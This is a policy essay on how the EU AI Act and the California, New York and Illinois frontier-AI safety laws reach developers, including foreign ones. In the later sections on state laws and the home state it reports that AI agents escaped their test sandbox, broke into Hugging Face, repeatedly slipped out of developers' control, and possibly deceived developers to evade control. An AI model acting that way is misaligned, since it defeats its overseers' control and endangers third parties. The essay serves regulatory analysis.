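Of the AI Office's 140 staff, 40 worked on AI safety in the months before its powers began, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Those 40 have to read the replies, follow incidents and decide which models to evaluate, in an industry where one developer may release several models a year. The Commission has been hiring, and Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the EU was expanding the office.

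A panel of 60 independent scientists can also alert the AI Office to systemic risks and advise it on evaluating models. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models. Its members serve in a personal capacity and most have university jobs, so they cannot replace permanent staff.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, but it must consider any contracts they had with a developer in the previous twelve months. This is sensible, since a tester who depends on a company for work may hesitate to criticise it. But the organisations with the most experience of testing frontier models often gained it by working with the developers, so a strict approach to independence would leave the Commission with few people who could make good use of employee-level access.

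A Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce its safeguards, Soares reports. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the legal powers exist, but thinks the AI Office needs more political backing, resources and technical expertise to use them quickly. The first formal cases are still being prepared, and the shortage of staff seems likely to limit enforcement sooner than the wording of the Act, at least for models already on sale.

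### The Brussels effect

The Commission may not need to supervise every laboratory if developers voluntarily apply EU rules everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this tendency the Brussels effect in 2012. A company that wants to sell in a large, strictly regulated market may find it cheaper to make one product that satisfies the strictest regulator than to make several versions. Bradford's theory depends on the product being hard to divide between markets, because a company that can easily make a European version has no reason to give the rest of the world the same protection.

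In 2018 Microsoft offered its customers worldwide the main rights that the GDPR gives to Europeans. Facebook instead moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American ones that year, which took them out of the regulation's reach.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, examined whether EU AI rules would spread abroad, two years before the EU adopted the AI Act. It distinguished a *de facto* effect, in which companies change their products worldwide to meet EU rules, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments copy the law. It tentatively predicted both for parts of the Act, with the *de facto* effect particularly likely for large American technology companies with high-risk systems. Anderljung now sits on the AI Office's scientific panel.

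Their main prediction is still untested, because the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Article 55 is already in force, and here the economics look favourable in one respect, since a developer would hardly train a second frontier model just for Europe. But the duties differ in how easily a developer can confine them to one market:

| Duty under Article 55 | Could a developer do it for Europe only? |
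|---|---|
| Evaluate the model | Hardly, because a dangerous ability found in a test is there in every country |
| Reduce risks | Partly, because changes made in training go everywhere but filters can differ by country |
| Report incidents | Yes, because the report goes to European authorities |
| Secure the model | Hardly, because a thief needs only one copy |

Testing and security are the practices that are hardest for a foreign state to control, and a developer would also find them hardest to limit to Europe. If the AI Office persuades a company to guard its model's parameters better, users in Brazil benefit as well.

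However, a company's worldwide safety practices may not result from EU law. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a framework for testing dangerous capabilities in 2023, before the Act was law. Pistillo notes that developers' policies now include thresholds for models that can automate AI research, and that California's safety law expressly mentions risks from internal use. When a company applies the same framework in Europe and America, it may be following the Code of Practice, its home state's law or its own earlier plans. The EU's influence would be clearer if a developer dropped a test or security measure where EU law did not apply, or added one after a request from the AI Office. No such change has become public since the August requests.

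Regional differences are easier to see in release dates and licence terms. OpenAI launched Sora late in Europe, and Meta's Llama 4 licence includes regional limits. Neither decision required different training or testing. Compliance inside Europe has also been uneven. Euractiv reports that before August, many developers had published only a thin summary of their training data or none at all, although this is one of the Act's less burdensome duties. Companies that are slow to follow a rule in Europe seem unlikely to apply it elsewhere.

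The evidence for a *de jure* effect is mixed too. South Korea's law, like the EU's, has a computing threshold and a rule on local representatives. But its threshold is ten times the EU's and matches the one in a 2023 US executive order. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (Bertuzzi, 2026) calls the Commission the world's most prominent regulator of AI, but other governments may watch it closely and still write their own rules.

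A developer can also respond by selling its most capable models in Europe later, or not at all. Bradford's theory assumes that leaving the market costs more than complying. That is likely for a company with many European customers, but less certain when the developer withholds only one model, especially if it can sell a slightly weaker one in the meantime. In May, Commission officials wanted to examine Mythos because of its capabilities, while they were still asking Anthropic to make it available in the EU. The power to demand access, which began in August, would help them little with the next model that a developer withholds from the EU.

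## American state safety laws and developers based elsewhere

OpenAI and Anthropic can keep a model out of Europe, but they would find it much harder to leave California, where both have their headquarters. California was the first American state to regulate how developers handle the most serious risks of their models. Its statute, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of the immediate duties in Illinois's SB 315 begin on the same day. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state laws. As written, these laws also cover developers based far outside the three states.

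### What the three laws require

The texts share most of their wording. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls or that have the same controlling owner.

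Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework that explains how they test for dangerous capabilities, use outside evaluators, protect unreleased parameters from theft and manage the risks of using their models internally. About every three months, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. The state laws therefore clearly cover some work on unreleased models, while the EU's AI Act may not.

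The developer decides what to promise in its framework, but the state can fine it for breaking those promises. A company that has promised to check whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon breaks the law if it skips the check, wherever its laboratory is. The drawback is that a company can limit its obligations by promising little.

The laws cover only catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The case of the woman whose assistant recommended the wrong dose falls far below that threshold, and none of the three laws lets an injured person sue.

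| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

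All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The figures for the Illinois fines come from a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells software to governments. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* adds that a developer can owe daily penalties for missing a filing deadline. New York's penalty for a missed deadline is $1,000 a day. A first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's revenue, whereas the EU can fine a developer up to 3%.

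The Illinois audit shows outsiders the most about what happens inside a laboratory. The developer must hire an independent auditor and provide access to all the material the auditor reasonably needs, though it may require the auditor to read the material on site. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, and the developer publishes a redacted copy. Like the European Commission, Illinois stays within the territorial limit on enforcement by ordering the developer to give access.

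Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) rightly treats the audit as the main difference between the states. California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous channel for employees' safety concerns, with the same monthly updates to the employee, although the paper presents the channel as an Illinois improvement.

### Development, deployment or operation in the state

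California's law has no territorial clause. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law from a database of AI legislation, defines a frontier developer without mentioning the state, and none of the safety duties depends on the developer acting there.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) limits the state's law to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". Deploying a model means making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. A developer in France that sells API access to a company in Manhattan has therefore deployed its model in New York.

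The Act does not define "operating", which makes sales through a foreign software firm harder to classify. Suppose the injured woman's state, C, is New York and the developer's model is above the threshold. The developer sold access to a firm in B, the developer's servers in A produce the answers, and the woman reads them in New York. New York could argue that the model operates partly where people use it. The developer could reply that only the software firm's assistant operates there.

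The clause also describes the model rather than the developer's conduct. If a New York bank downloads a Chinese open-weight model above the threshold and runs it on its own computers, the model is operating in New York even if the developer doesn't know about the bank. The Chinese developer, if it is large, would then have to publish a framework. The duty to file a disclosure statement is narrower because it applies only if the developer itself develops, deploys or operates a model in the state, though offering the parameters for download there may well count as deploying.

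Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model wholly or partly in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement. The sections on frameworks, audits and incident reports do not repeat the condition that the activity take place in Illinois.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that all three laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, and so practically every major frontier developer in the world. That is a fair reading of New York's text but may go too far for California, where courts presume that state statutes do not apply to conduct elsewhere. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the California Supreme Court relied on that presumption when it refused to apply the state's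 unfair competition law to overtime that non-residents had worked in other states. A court would probably limit SB 53 to developers that offer a model to Californians or do some of the work in California. The state would also need personal jurisdiction over the developer before it could collect a fine in court.

### Foreign developers and the thresholds

A developer that has never trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations has no duties under any of the three laws, regardless of its sales in New York. The usual rough estimate of the operations in a training run is six times the number of parameters active at one time, multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for V3, the model underlying R1, which gives about 3.3×10²⁴ operations. Moonshot, a Beijing developer, reported 32 billion and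 15.5 trillion for its July 2025 model, Kimi K2, which gives about 3.0×10²⁴.

Both models are old, and these estimates leave out later fine-tuning, which counts under the statutes. But a successor could use twenty times as much computing and still fall below the threshold. None of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba or the French developer Mistral appears to have announced a model above it.

The revenue test would matter only after a developer had crossed the computing threshold:

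- Alibaba, with annual revenue well over $100 billion, passes easily.
- DeepSeek publishes little about its sales, but its founder also controls a hedge fund, High-Flyer, whose income would count as an affiliate's.
- Moonshot's position could depend on Alibaba, which disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36% of the company. Whether a stake of that size amounts to control is debatable, and later investors have probably diluted it.
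- Mistral's chief executive predicted early in 2026 that revenue would exceed €1 billion that year. If he was right, Mistral will pass the revenue test in 2027.

The New York legislature's first version of its AI safety law also covered models trained by distillation from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to DLA Piper (2025). That clause might have applied to a foreign developer that cheaply built a strong model by training it on an American model's answers. The final law dropped the clause, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

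Crowell & Moring report a projection that about 30 models will be trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, which would bring more foreign developers under the state laws. A statement by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes that projection less certain. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, he wrote that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had usually been too high and that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities.

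If Kaplan's count matches the legal one, California did not require Anthropic to publish a safety report on most of those models. The two counts may differ, because the statute adds the computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original training run. One model above the threshold makes Anthropic a frontier developer, but the framework and reporting rules apply only to its frontier models. The state also has to trust the developer's count, since SB 53 does not require companies to publish their computing figures.

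The consequences are greater for foreign developers, because companies with fewer chips have the most reason to get more out of each operation. Such a developer could match last year's American models without ever coming under these laws. The three state laws set only a compute threshold, and none has an equivalent of the EU's power to designate a model below its threshold.

There are still reasons to use computing power as the test. A developer can predict the amount before training starts, and the California legislature wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. SB 53 also requires the state's technology department to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definitions. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify them, which they cannot do with the present threshold.

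No foreign developer is publicly known to have published a framework because of these laws. Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates published theirs before SB 53 existed. Incident reports are confidential in all three states, so a foreign company could have filed one without the public knowing. California's first annual summary of incidents, due from January 2027, will not name companies. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had broken out of tests, but that similar incidents may have happened at Mistral and the Chinese developers. The first public evidence of foreign developers complying may come from New York, which must publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements.

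### Constitutional limits

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states and with foreign countries. The Supreme Court has interpreted this power as also limiting the states. This limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, mainly stops a state from favouring its own businesses over those from elsewhere. Developers have argued that one state's AI law in effect regulates the whole country, because a company cannot easily train a separate model for that state.

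*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) badly weakened the argument that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control commerce outside it. Industry groups had made that argument against a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very cramped pens. The law mostly affects farms elsewhere, because nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. All nine justices rejected any such general rule, since many state laws affect business elsewhere and the groups had not claimed that California was protecting its own producers.

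The justices disagreed about an older test, under which a court can strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Most of them thought the test survives, but the farmers' claim failed by five votes to four. A challenge to the AI laws would probably fail too, because they treat local and outside developers alike, and a company can publish one framework for all three states and meet the shortest reporting deadline everywhere. The Illinois audit is more expensive, but a developer needs only one a year.

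SB 53's weak point is that it doesn't specify its territorial reach. In *Ross*, the Court distinguished *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), which concerned an Illinois takeover law that regulated transactions between people with no connection to Illinois. A Chinese developer that had never offered a model in California could rely on that distinction if the state tried to fine it under SB 53. MultiState thinks New York's territorial clause could help protect the RAISE Act from such a challenge.

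A state also has little room to act in foreign affairs. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers doing business in the state disclose policies that they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. Many of the policyholders were Holocaust victims. The president had negotiated with European governments for voluntary settlements, and five justices held that the law interfered with that approach.

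Like the insurance law, SB 53 demands information about what a company did abroad. But it applies to every developer above the thresholds, and it does not interfere with any federal agreement, since none covers developers' safety records. If the United States and China agreed on how to share test results, a state law that demanded more from DeepSeek would be much closer to the law in *Garamendi*. A state law aimed specifically at Chinese models would also be at greater risk of being struck down. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Court struck down a Massachusetts law penalising companies that did business with Burma, because the law undermined the sanctions Congress had chosen.

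### Federal attempts to displace the laws

Congress could override the three laws by statute. In November 2025, supporters of that idea tried to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose the ban, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). Congress left the ban out of the bill.

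President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would override many state rules.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. The Justice Department would have to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal rule, and *Ross* has made the constitutional argument harder. States have continued to legislate. According to Pozza, Scott and White, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order and an amended version in March 2026, and Illinois followed in July. Congress does not appear to have passed an overriding statute by early December 2026, and by then New York had opened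 registration for developers.

All three state laws let a developer meet its duty to report incidents by complying with a federal standard that the state accepts as equivalent. Illinois will accept only a federal standard that also requires independent audits.

In December 2025 the developer xAI sued over another California law, which requires companies to reveal what data they used for training. xAI called it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). This argument is weaker against SB 53, which lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they publish.

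### The home state

California's best-known attempt to change how a developer tests does not depend on the thresholds. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, KQED explained that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Under the law, most kinds of incident count as critical only if they kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm.

SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade control, except in an evaluation designed to produce that behaviour. KQED read the exception as covering OpenAI's test. California could answer that OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, not how well they could deceive it, but the state would still have to prove that the models deceived OpenAI and that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

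When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, he relied on older laws. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experiments were strictly controlled, although it had removed safeguards from the models and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. He wants an injunction as well as penalties, so if he wins, a judge in San Francisco could order OpenAI to change how it tests unreleased models. The EU's requests over the same incident may not cover that testing.

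California has had trouble getting information even from a developer based in the state. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. It allegedly answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. But a California judge can order OpenAI to hand over its records and make its employees testify, and can punish a refusal.

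Other states further away are trying to do the same. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and the Iowa Attorney General's Office led a group of states that demanded more transparency about the attack. The Florida Attorney General's Office had sued OpenAI in June under Florida's consumer protection law. OpenAI can dispute these states' jurisdiction, but its staff, money and records are in the United States, so a Florida judgment would be far easier to collect from OpenAI in San Francisco than from a developer in Hangzhou.

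The Federal Trade Commission can act nationwide. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and it reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic said the investigation could force it to change how it designs its models (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The agency's authority covers foreign practices that injure Americans, so it could also investigate DeepSeek, but it could not make DeepSeek's engineers testify if they stayed in China.

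Another obstacle is China's Data Security Law of 2021, which forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. If New York demanded DeepSeek's test records, DeepSeek might be unable to comply without breaking Chinese law.

A state would then have to look for an American company that supplies the model. SB 53 puts no safety duties on a cloud company that only hosts someone else's model. New York's law is less clear, because its $1,000 daily penalty applies to "any person" who deploys or operates a large frontier model in the state without the required disclosure statement. The state might argue that this includes a cloud company selling an unregistered foreign model. The company would answer that only the developer has to file a statement, which is probably the better reading.
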